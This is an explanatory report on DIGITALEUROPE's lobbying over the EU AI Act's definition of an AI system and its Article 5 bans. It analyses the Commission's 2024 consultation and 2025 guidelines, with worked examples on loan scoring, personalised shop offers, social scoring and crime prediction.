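# DIGITALEUROPE's submission on the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system and its prohibited practices

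## The consultation, the law behind it and DIGITALEUROPE

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that the Act applies directly in all 27 member states, though they may still need national laws to appoint regulators. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses outright and allows "high-risk systems" only if they meet strict requirements. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity.

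In November 2024 the European Commission asked companies, public bodies, researchers and citizens how it should explain Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which defines an "AI system", and Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps apply the Act, ran the consultation. The Commission used the answers in preparing two sets of guidelines, which it published in February 2025. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association in Brussels, had been lobbying on both articles since before the legislators agreed on the text.

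### DIGITALEUROPE and its position

DIGITALEUROPE's *About us* page puts its membership at 109 corporations and 41 national trade associations, representing more than 45,000 businesses. Nearly all of those businesses must belong through a national association. Digital Watch's online profile, *DIGITALEUROPE*, says the association was founded in 1999 and works in information technology, communications technology and consumer electronics. In its recent papers on the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE also argues for manufacturers of machinery and medical devices, who build AI into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

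Searches of the association's website and of published contributions found no copy of DIGITALEUROPE's answer to the consultation, so its date, form and length remain unknown. Its position has to be drawn from other papers, of which the closest in subject dates from October 2023. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were then negotiating the final text of the Act. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked for a "focused" definition of AI, in line with international frameworks such as that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the full version of the paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) also called for precise wording of the bans, including the one on social scoring, "to avoid unintended restrictions".

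The legislators granted part of this. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. How focused the definition is and how precise the bans are depend largely on interpretation, which was the subject of the 2024 consultation.

After the guidelines came out, the association turned to other issues. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), from June 2025, proposed changes to the Act itself, including later deadlines for high-risk systems, no compulsory registration, and no access to source code for the authorities. The association did not ask for a new Article 3(1) or narrower bans, and its proposal to exempt systems already on the market from new duties was "without prejudice to prohibited AI practices". It did want a broader research exemption that would cover commercial research and development up to the point of sale, which would reduce the Act's reach without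 changing the definition. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from February, has no heading on the definition or the bans either. The association may have found the guidelines acceptable, or it may have decided to focus on the high-risk rules, which take up most of both papers.

### The definition, the bans and the fines

Article 3(1) defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the Act, this capacity for "inference" distinguishes AI from ordinary software. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, describes what the definition is meant to include and exclude.

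Any legal analysis under the Act starts with the definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes as key to the scope of the whole Act. Software that does not meet the definition is not subject to the high-risk requirements or to the bans in Article 5, which cover only AI systems. For example, a company might rank its customers with a program that only executes rules written by its staff. The ranking might look a lot like social scoring, but if the program is not an AI system, Article 5 does not apply, and any objection has to rest on data protection law, consumer law or some other rule. (The Act separately defines general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.) A trade association that wants the bans to cover less can therefore try to narrow either the definition or Article 5.

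Article 5 originally contained eight bans, lettered (a) to (h):

- (a) harmful manipulation: subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- (b) harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability;
- (c) social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- (d) predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits;
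- (e) untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases;
- (f) emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) biometric categorisation to infer sensitive traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- (h) real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions.

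Several of these turn on "biometric data", which means personal data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban was added by the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the European Commission announced. The omnibus began as a proposal to postpone and simplify requirements. According to DIGITALEUROPE's February 2026 description, the proposal would by default have postponed the high-risk requirements to August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to December 2027 for the other high-risk systems, which had been due to comply from August 2026. It also dealt with registration, the handling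 of sensitive data to correct bias, and systems already on the market. It did not change the wording of Article 3(1) or the eight original bans. The consultation and the February 2025 guidelines concern the 2024 text in any case.

A breach of Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) puts the maximum at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 700 million. For most other breaches, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

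These fines became available only on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by the same month, but DIGITALEUROPE reported in February 2026 that only a limited number had finished doing so. In much of the EU, companies therefore spent the first year of the bans facing the prospect of very large fines, with no fully established regulator to consult. This made the Commission's non-binding guidance more important than such guidance usually is.

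### The questionnaire

The consultation ran for four weeks, from 13 November to 11 December 2024, in English only. AIOTI's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024) shows how it was designed. It is the form that AIOTI, an alliance for AI and connected devices, completed and submitted on 10 December. Anyone could respond, including AI companies, trade unions and members of the public. Respondents could skip anything that did not concern them, and an organisation could submit one collective answer for several others.

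The first of the two parts dealt with the definition. The Commission had divided Article 3(1) into seven elements and asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it was to clarify each one further. Respondents had 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, to give their reasons, and another 1,500 to name software they thought was not an AI system and explain why.

In the second part, the Commission took the eight bans one at a time. For each one, it set out the ban's purpose and the points it planned to cover in the guidelines, then asked questions and requested examples of AI systems that respondents knew of or found hard to classify. The last question was about how the bans interact with other EU law.

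The Commission wrote in the introduction that the Act had already fixed the legal concepts, and it asked for practical examples and issues that it could clarify. This left little room to argue about what the law ought to be. An association that wanted a narrow definition therefore had to name a type of software, show in 250 words why that software lacked one of the seven elements, and hope that the Commission would include the example in the guidelines.

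A high rating means only that a respondent found an element unclear, so it doesn't show how they wanted it interpreted. A company that wanted a narrow reading of "infers" and a civil liberties group that wanted a broad one could both give it a 10. AIOTI gave all seven elements a 5 and put its requests in the text boxes.

### Who answered

The Commission hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, to analyse the answers. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers 88 questions, including the opening ones about the respondents. There were about 383 respondents, judging by the percentages and head counts it reports.

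Industry made up 47.2% of respondents, comprising industry organisations and those acting for them (20.9%), providers of AI systems (15.1%) and deployers (11.2%). Civil society organisations accounted for 14.1%, academia for 10.7% and public authorities for about 8%. Only 5.74%, or about 22 people, answered as citizens. About 84% of respondents had their headquarters or home in the EU. Germany (72 respondents), Belgium (58) and France (39) were well ahead of other countries, and 25 respondents came from the United States. Belgium ranked second presumably in part because many European associations have offices in Brussels.

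CEPS concluded that industry and technical stakeholders were heavily over-represented and that the consultation might not reflect the interests of those AI affects most. This is hard to dispute as a description of the sample, but it is weaker evidence of influence. The Commission was collecting examples, and one good example from a single respondent could count for more than fifty ratings. About 18% of respondents also said they were answering on behalf of other organisations, so a federation of thousands of companies and a private citizen each count as one response.

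CEPS names some respondents, including Microsoft, the digital rights groups Access Now and Electronic Frontier Foundation, the consumer organisation BEUC and the trade association MedTech Europe. DIGITALEUROPE is not among the examples in its overview of who took part, but that proves little because CEPS chose the examples to show the range of respondents and did not list them all.

### The guidelines and their legal force

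Article 96 of the Act obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on both subjects. When it launched the consultation, the Commission said the guidelines would help authorities and companies ahead of 2 February 2025, when the definition and the bans began to apply. It narrowly missed that date, publishing the guidelines on prohibited practices (the "prohibitions guidelines") on 4 February and those on the definition (the "definition guidelines") on 6 February, about eight weeks after the consultation closed. Agence Europe's *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025), a news item of 3 February, reported that the rules had taken effect while the Commission was still slow to publish its guidance on the bans.

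Both were formally drafts, because the Commission had approved their content but only adopted them later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the prohibitions guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025.

The public could not compare the guidelines with the consultation results until May 2025, when the Commission released the CEPS analysis. According to a 14 May notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2025), the Commission also drew on other feedback when drafting the guidelines. A match between a passage in the guidelines and an industry group's known position therefore does not show that the group's answer led to the passage. Other respondents may have asked for the same thing, or the Commission may have reached the same view by itself.

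Neither set of guidelines is binding. The European Commission points out that authoritative interpretation of the bans belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can read Article 5 more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does. Paul, Weiss nonetheless expects the prohibitions guidelines to persuade regulators and courts. The European Commission writes in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that the definition guidelines will change as new questions and uses arise. A company whose product matches one of the Commission's examples of permitted software therefore has a good argument before a national regulator, but no guarantee in court.

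## Which software counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act packs the whole definition into one sentence. The definition guidelines divide it into the same seven elements as the questionnaire:

1. The system is machine-based, meaning that it runs on hardware and software. Quantum computers qualify, and so do biological ones if they can compute.
2. Its design lets it operate "with varying levels of autonomy".
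3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may go on learning while people use it.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit. A developer can write an objective into the code, or it can arise from the training data.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. The outputs are, for example, predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

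Most of these elements exclude very little software. All software runs on a machine and has some objective, and nearly any output can influence a virtual environment, which the European Commission takes to include data flows and other software. The Commission also accepts that ordinary programs produce predictions and recommendations. The remaining elements are autonomy and inference, and most of the argument is about inference.

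The Commission distinguishes between a system's development and its use, and a system can meet the definition even if some elements appear in only one of these phases. For example, a model that learned from data during development and has not changed since can still be an AI system.

Recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as two families of techniques that make inference possible. In the second, a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. This family makes the contrast difficult, because people write the rules of a medical expert system just as they write the rules of a payroll program. The difference must be that the expert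 system draws conclusions from its rules instead of only carrying them out.

### DIGITALEUROPE's case for a narrow definition

Only DIGITALEUROPE's answer to the 2024 consultation would show which of the seven elements it asked the Commission to clarify. In earlier papers, however, it named software that it wanted to keep out of the Act and explained why.

DIGITALEUROPE made its fullest argument in August 2021, four months after the Commission proposed the Act. The proposal's definition relied on a list of techniques in an annex. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) called the definition "too wide" and objected to including logic-based and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods. It regarded these as rather "basic" algorithms. It argued that many programs that use them raise no major concerns about data, opacity,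 safety or reliability, yet their makers would still have to work out whether the law applied to software that people would not normally call AI.

The association suggested limiting the definition to techniques that might pose a high risk "due to their evolving nature" or some other aspect of how they work. This is the weak part of its case. People can use the same regression formula to forecast ice cream sales or decide who gets a mortgage, so a technique has no fixed level of risk. DIGITALEUROPE accepted this elsewhere in the paper, where it praised the draft for focusing on what people use a system for. The argument from legal uncertainty is better because it holds even if some simple programs do harm.

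The passage on the definition in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (October 2023) no longer objects to particular techniques. The association now named NIST, the US standards institute, as a model alongside the OECD, and said that alignment would help international standards and give European companies access to foreign markets. Of the two drafts under negotiation, it found the Parliament's wording closer to international practice and the Council's better at separating AI from "merely advanced software systems", because the Council explicitly mentioned autonomy and system-generated outputs. It asked the legislators to combine the two.

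The final Article 3(1) follows the OECD's definition but still covers the logic-based methods that DIGITALEUROPE objected to in 2021, so following the OECD's definition does not necessarily make a definition narrow.

### What other respondents wanted

Other industry groups made similar requests in the consultation. CEPS reported strong demand for more precise definitions of adaptiveness, inference and autonomy, and a widespread worry that the Act would accidentally cover traditional software. The software industry association BSA (2024) emphasised alignment with the OECD. AFME, an association for Europe's financial markets, rated the need to clarify "infers" 10 out of 10 in its response, *AI Act consultation* (2024), and asked where "basic data processing" ends.

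FEDMA (2024), a federation of data and marketing businesses, wrote in its draft feedback that AI is typically dynamic, learning-based and non-deterministic, whereas traditional systems follow static, hard-coded rules. This distinction is easy to apply, but it doesn't fit the law or the technology. A neural network with fixed weights can return the same output for the same input every time, and Recital 12 expressly includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge and learn nothing from data.

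Some civil society groups wanted a broader definition. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed covering any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs can influence an environment, even if the system has no autonomy. Its definition also drops the requirement of inference, so a spreadsheet might qualify.

### Inference, autonomy and adaptiveness in the guidelines

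The European Commission calls inference an "indispensable condition", but in a narrow sense any program, even a pocket calculator's, infers when it works out a result from an input. The Commission therefore looks at how the program got its method. If the developers used machine learning or a logic-based technique to build the system, it can "infer how" to generate outputs. One of the Commission's examples is a spam filter, which learns which features matter from a large number of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, without anyone writing the rule it applies.

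Under the guidelines, the autonomy requirement excludes hardly any systems, because only those that work entirely under manual control lack autonomy. Even if a person types in all the data, a program still has some independence as long as it produces an output that the person did not exactly specify. DIGITALEUROPE had praised the Council's draft for mentioning autonomy, and the word is in the Act. The Commission describes inference as the key to a system's autonomy, so the two elements largely overlap.

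Adaptiveness is optional under Article 3(1), which states that a system "may" have it. That rules out DIGITALEUROPE's 2021 idea of a definition built around techniques that evolve. The Commission had little choice given the wording, and the result is sensible, because if the Act required continued learning, a provider could escape it by freezing a model before selling it.

### The four exclusions

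The European Commission complicates its guidelines by also excluding some systems that do infer, on the ground that they do so only "in a narrow manner" and have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. It describes four groups of software outside the definition, not all of which infer even in this limited sense.

Systems for improving mathematical optimisation are the most controversial group. In the Commission's examples, a weather model may use machine learning to approximate the physics of clouds and speed up the forecast, and a satellite operator may use it to predict network traffic and distribute bandwidth. According to the Commission, such systems may adjust themselves, but they do so to compute more efficiently, not to change how they make decisions "in an intelligent way". The same passage mentions "linear or logistic regression methods", which are among the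 most common tools in statistics. It also suggests that many years of use may indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing.

The exclusion for basic data processing covers a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales by region. The Commission notes that the dashboard does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote.

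Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good solutions when an exact solution would take too long to find. An example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from any games.

The last group is simple prediction systems, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or one that estimates how long a customer support request will take from the mean of past requests. The Commission admits that these may technically count as machine learning but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

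These exclusions fit poorly with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, yet the chess program it excludes is a standard example of search. It names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. That difference probably matters to medical device makers, for whom DIGITALEUROPE also lobbies.

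The table compares DIGITALEUROPE's known requests with the outcome. The 2021 requests concerned the first draft of the Act, so the table shows only how close the final position came to them.

| Request | Outcome in the Act and the guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Align the definition with the OECD's (2023) | Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's wording | Met |
| Mention autonomy and system-generated outputs (2023) | Article 3(1) mentions both, though autonomy excludes only fully manual systems | Met, with little effect |
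| Draw the Act's scope precisely (2023) | The Commission gives examples but requires a case-by-case assessment | Partly met |
| Leave out basic statistical methods (2021) | Averages and descriptive statistics are out, machine learning is generally in, and regression is in dispute | Partly met |
| Leave out search and optimisation (2021) | Both are on the list of AI techniques, but some uses are out | Partly met |
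| Leave out logic-based methods (2021) | Recital 12 includes them | Refused |
| Leave out Bayesian estimation (2021) | The Commission does not mention it | No answer |
| Cover only potentially high-risk techniques (2021) | The definition does not depend on risk | Refused |

The European Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025 without fixing the inconsistencies. It changed the cover page, document number and status, but the wording, including the misprints, is the same as in the draft it had approved on 6 February.

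### An illustration: three ways to score a loan applicant

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay. One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, has missed one payment in the past two years and has been in the same job for four years. These figures are invented.

A bank's staff could write a rule that declines any applicant who has missed a payment in the past two years or earns less than 2,000 euros a month. A program that applies this rule is not an AI system, because people alone defined the rule and the program just executes it.

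The bank could also use logistic regression. Its analysts take the records of past borrowers, and an algorithm finds the weights that best fit who repaid and who didn't. Suppose it arrives at this score, with income in thousands of euros a month:

score = 0.5 + (0.8 × income) − (1.2 × missed payments) + (0.1 × years in job)

For this applicant, the score is 0.5 + 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.7. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts this score to a repayment probability of about 85%. If the bank requires 90%, the program declines the application. Without the missed payment, the score would be 2.9 and the probability about 95%, so the applicant would get the loan.

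Finally, the bank could train a neural network on the same records. With the same three inputs and two layers of 50 units each, the network would have about 2,800 adjustable numbers, compared with the regression's four. It might estimate the probability at 87% and also decline the loan. The Commission describes this kind of machine learning at length, and the network is clearly an AI system.

The regression is the difficult case. A bank that wants it excluded can point out that the Commission names logistic regression in the passage on exclusions, and that lenders have long used the method. It could add that a model with four weights has little capacity to analyse complex patterns.

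There are better arguments that the bank's model is an AI system. The algorithm learned the weights from examples with known outcomes, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, and the Commission's own examples of AI include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions. The exclusion also appears under the heading of improving mathematical optimisation, but the bank is using the model to decide whom to lend to, not to make a calculation run faster. The sentence that mentions regression can be read as covering only systems that speed up or approximate regression, not regression models themselves, although the next sentence suggests otherwise. The exclusion for simple predictions doesn't clearly apply either, since its examples are mostly averages and this model weighs three facts about a particular person.

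The two statistical models are also hard to separate technically, since a neural network with no hidden layers and a standard output function is a logistic regression. The regression is equally hard to distinguish from the handwritten rule while the program is running. If the bank's staff had chosen the same four weights from experience, the program would do the same arithmetic but fall outside the Act. The only difference is where the weights came from. Since the Commission's reading of "infers how" focuses on the building phase, that difference should be decisive, and the regression should count as an AI system.

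DIGITALEUROPE itself described credit scoring as a high-risk use in its 2023 paper, so whether a scoring model counts as an AI system decides whether the lender must meet the Act's strict requirements, and whether the ban on social scoring could ever apply. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an analysis of the February draft on the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that insurers and lenders commonly use regression for underwriting and credit scoring. It predicts that the exclusion would be "hugely impactful" if it survived into the final guidelines, which it did, but warns that regulators and courts might not follow it.

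### The critics and the best replies

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, rejects the exclusion of regression. It argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act still covers logistic regression when authorities use it for decisions about people, such as who is eligible for essential public benefits. ICCL reasons that the Commission's own grounds for exclusion don't apply here, because they cover systems that adjust themselves only to compute more efficiently, while a model that helps decide on benefits adjusts how decisions are made.

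ICCL also sees a contradiction with Recital 12, according to which an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". The Commission writes that the excluded regression models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Both statements can be true only if the recital describes just the kind of inference found in AI systems, and a weaker kind exists. Neither Article 3(1) nor the passages of Recital 12 that the Commission quotes mention a weaker kind, and the Commission gives no test for recognising it.

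ICCL's objection to using a method's age as a criterion is just as strong, because how long people have used a technique doesn't show whether it infers. The European Commission illustrates the problem by counting even the "early generation" of expert systems as AI. The Act already accounts for a system's age elsewhere. The Commission notes in a footnote that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 benefit from a "grandfathering" clause in any case. As DIGITALEUROPE explained in June 2025, this clause spares existing systems from new obligations unless their design changes significantly. The bans still apply to these systems, but not to software excluded from the definition.

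The best reply to ICCL is that the Commission promised less than its critics assume. It writes that optimisation systems "may" be excluded under certain conditions, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that no list can settle a system's status automatically. On that view, regression is mentioned only as an example in a particular context, and a regulator can still treat a credit-scoring model as AI. The law firm Freshfields, in its commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, sees this case-by-case approach as an answer to companies that feared for their long-running automated systems. The approach may reassure them and it answers ICCL's criticism, but it also makes the exclusion much less useful to industry. Companies must still assess their conventional software, which is the work DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to spare them.

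Industry also argues that a regression is more transparent than a network. Anyone can see from the regression in the example that a missed payment lowers the score by 1.2, while an applicant would learn very little from a network's 2,800 numbers. This is a fair reason to regulate the two differently, but a weaker one for exempting the regression altogether, since a model that learned from unfair lending decisions will repeat them however easy it is to read.

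The text of the Act supports the Commission's definition over CAIDP Europe's broader one. The legislators required inference and said that the definition should exclude simpler software, and non-binding guidelines cannot change that. The Commission also stresses that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties apply only to certain uses. This limits the burden a broad definition would impose, and so weakens the case for a narrow one.

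DIGITALEUROPE may have drawn a similar conclusion when it turned to other ways of limiting the Act's reach. In June 2025 it wanted to broaden the exemption for AI systems "specifically developed" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, because it worried that this wording would leave out companies that use general-purpose AI to develop medicines. It also complained about attempts to classify AI-based cybersecurity components as safety components, which can make them high-risk. In February 2026 it supported a proposal to stop requiring providers to register systems that pass the filter in Article 6(3). Under this filter, a system in a listed high-risk area escapes the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A company that uses the filter still has an AI system, however, and must still comply with Article 5.

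## The bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and crime prediction

Each of the first four bans in Article 5 applies only when several conditions are all met, so many disputes will be about whether one of them is missing. In its October 2023 paper, DIGITALEUROPE called for precise wording of the bans in general and supported banning practices "proven to be particularly harmful". The paper discusses social scoring directly and advertising briefly, but contains no request about exploitation or crime prediction.

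The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) partly meets the general request for precision. The Commission writes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Only the second reason clearly supports a narrow reading. But the Commission also calls its examples "merely indicative" and requires a separate assessment of every case.

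### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
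4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

"Subliminal" techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. "Purposefully manipulative" techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The word "purposefully" is misleading, because the European Commission includes systems that learned to manipulate from their training data without anyone intending it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice in a scam. A chatbot that only gets facts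 wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health.

"Material distortion" means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission takes its approach from EU consumer law, under which an authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The authority only has to show that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets. If the manipulation is too personalised for the average person to be a useful test, the authority can look at particular individuals.

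"Significant harm" can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. A bruise would normally be too minor, while a serious injury would count. The Commission gives no figure for financial harm.

Lawful persuasion, by contrast, is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The European Commission places personalised recommendations in this category if they are based on transparent algorithms and users' own preferences and controls. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and freely agree.

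DIGITALEUROPE had asked the legislators to keep the Parliament's statement that lawful advertising is not a "subliminal technique". The final Act partly met this request. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation. However, the Commission treats compliance with data protection and consumer law only as a sign that a practice is probably allowed. A full exemption would have been hard to justify, since an advertisement can comply with older laws and still manipulate people in ways those laws did not anticipate.

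The association also wanted the Parliament's exemption for therapeutic AI to cover other medical purposes, such as diagnosis and prevention. The Commission exempts lawful medical treatment from the bans on manipulation and exploitation, such as psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation with the patient's explicit consent. This request was also partly met, and the remaining gap matters little here because diagnosis rarely requires manipulating the patient.

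### Exploitation of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) also applies only if someone markets or uses an AI system, the system materially distorts behaviour, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system must exploit a vulnerability that results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than use a manipulative technique. Nobody has to show that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the law assumes that vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves.

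DIGITALEUROPE's silence on this ban is a little surprising, since its members in 2023 included Google, Meta, Banco Santander and ING, and the ban's limits matter to both advertisers and banks. The European Commission counts extreme poverty, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment as specific situations, but not loneliness, which anyone can experience. Targeting customers by their phone model, the size of their city or their travel habits generally falls outside the ban. Accidental bias does not automatically count as exploitation, but it can if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific socio-economic situation and is likely to harm them significantly, yet does not correct the bias.

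The Commission recommends a "precautionary approach" for vulnerable groups when the harm is uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with its instruction to interpret the bans narrowly, and the Commission does not say which takes priority.

### An illustration: a shop's personalised offers

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to choose the offers each customer sees. The table shows four versions of the system, with invented figures.

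| What the shop does | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It recommends headphones based on past purchases, explains why, and lets customers turn the feature off | Starting point: open persuasion | Allowed |
| It secretly infers customers' moods from their browsing and charges 10 euros more when they are most likely to buy | The technique is manipulative | Probably not banned, because the harm is small |
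| It uses the same hidden technique to sell 5,000-euro loans to customers who cannot afford them and would otherwise have refused | The harm is significant | Very likely banned under Article 5(1)(a) |
| It stops inferring moods and instead targets ruinous loans at desperate people in low-income postcodes, who would otherwise have refused | The system exploits an economic vulnerability | Banned under Article 5(1)(b) |

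The European Commission describes hidden emotion recognition that raises prices as manipulation, but manipulation without significant harm is not banned. The shop could still break consumer law, which has no such threshold. The ban would probably not apply even if a million customers each lost 10 euros. The scale would count towards significant harm, but the Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant.

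The last version closely follows the Commission's example of advertising predatory financial products to poor people. The data and marketing businesses that FEDMA represents therefore face less risk from personalisation itself than from using it to sell harmful products.

### Social scoring

DIGITALEUROPE's most specific request about these four bans concerned social scoring. The ban in Article 5(1)(c) has three conditions:

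1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to bad treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

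Meeting either test in the third condition is enough. A welfare agency would meet the first if it estimated the risk of benefit fraud from claimants' behaviour on social media. A municipality would meet the second if it withdrew benefits from residents for returning library books late or doing too little volunteering. The treatment doesn't have to cause any particular harm. The European Commission counts an extra fraud inspection prompted by a score as unfavourable treatment, and even a reward can qualify because it leaves other people worse off.

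In the 2024 consultation, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a clear distinction between unacceptable social scoring, high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and lower-risk uses such as scoring the risk of fraud. CEPS listed social scoring among the practices that worried respondents most and found a strong consensus that the guidelines needed to be clearer.

The European Commission accepts that credit scoring, fraud prevention and insurance underwriting are legitimate, but it does not exempt them as categories. Lawfulness depends on the data and on what happens to the person:

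- **Credit:** A lender may use income, expenses and other relevant financial circumstances. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive excludes information from social networks and special categories of personal data, which include health data.
- **Fraud:** A company may assess customers using relevant data, such as their transactions and past history, if the consequences are proportionate.
- **Insurance:** A car insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car records speeding, provided that the increase is proportionate to the risk.

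The shop in the example could also score its customers and offer faster refunds to those who rarely return goods, as long as everyone else could still use the standard returns process.

Companies in the same industries can also break the ban. The Commission's examples include a credit agency that decides on housing loans using unrelated personal characteristics, and a life insurer that sets premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank. Credit scores may also count as evaluations. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit score was a form of profiling, and the Commission says such profiling may meet the second condition.

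This request was partly met. A bank can check its data against the Consumer Credit Directive, which sets a fairly precise boundary. For customer fraud checks, the Commission cites no comparable list and relies on general terms such as "objectively relevant". The Commission also expects providers and deployers to show the authorities that their scoring is legitimate, the data relevant and any bad treatment justified. Companies must therefore document even the fraud scoring that DIGITALEUROPE considered lower-risk, unless the software is simple enough to fall outside the definition of an AI system.

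### Crime prediction

Article 5(1)(d) also has three conditions. The AI system must assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence; it must do so based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics; and someone must market the system, put it into service for this purpose or use it. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a high threshold and notes that the Act doesn't ban all crime prediction.

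The most important word in the ban on crime prediction is "solely". A police system that predicts terrorism only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status meets this condition. If the system also considers other evidence, the ban may no longer apply, but the European Commission says this evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful". In the Commission's example, the police may use an AI system to help assess two suspects who took part in dark web chats about buying weapons, because people already have objective and verifiable facts linking the suspects to a crime.

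The exception is broad enough that the Commission also allows a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to consult a risk assessment tool trained on data such as age group, income and employment status. The judge's assessment draws on the facts of the case, but the tool's prediction may still depend heavily on personal characteristics. How well the judge's assessment works as a safeguard depends on how readily judges disagree with the tool.

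The ban on crime prediction could affect fraud scoring because fraud is usually a crime. On this ban, the Commission met DIGITALEUROPE's request to protect ordinary fraud scoring. The ban can cover businesses that perform law enforcement tasks, act on behalf of the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. It does not cover a company that assesses customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests, as long as any link to criminal offences is incidental. The online shop can therefore screen orders for signs of payment fraud. A bank needs to be more careful when it screens customers for money laundering, because it has a legal duty to do so, but it stays outside the ban if it follows the anti-money laundering rules on data and human review.

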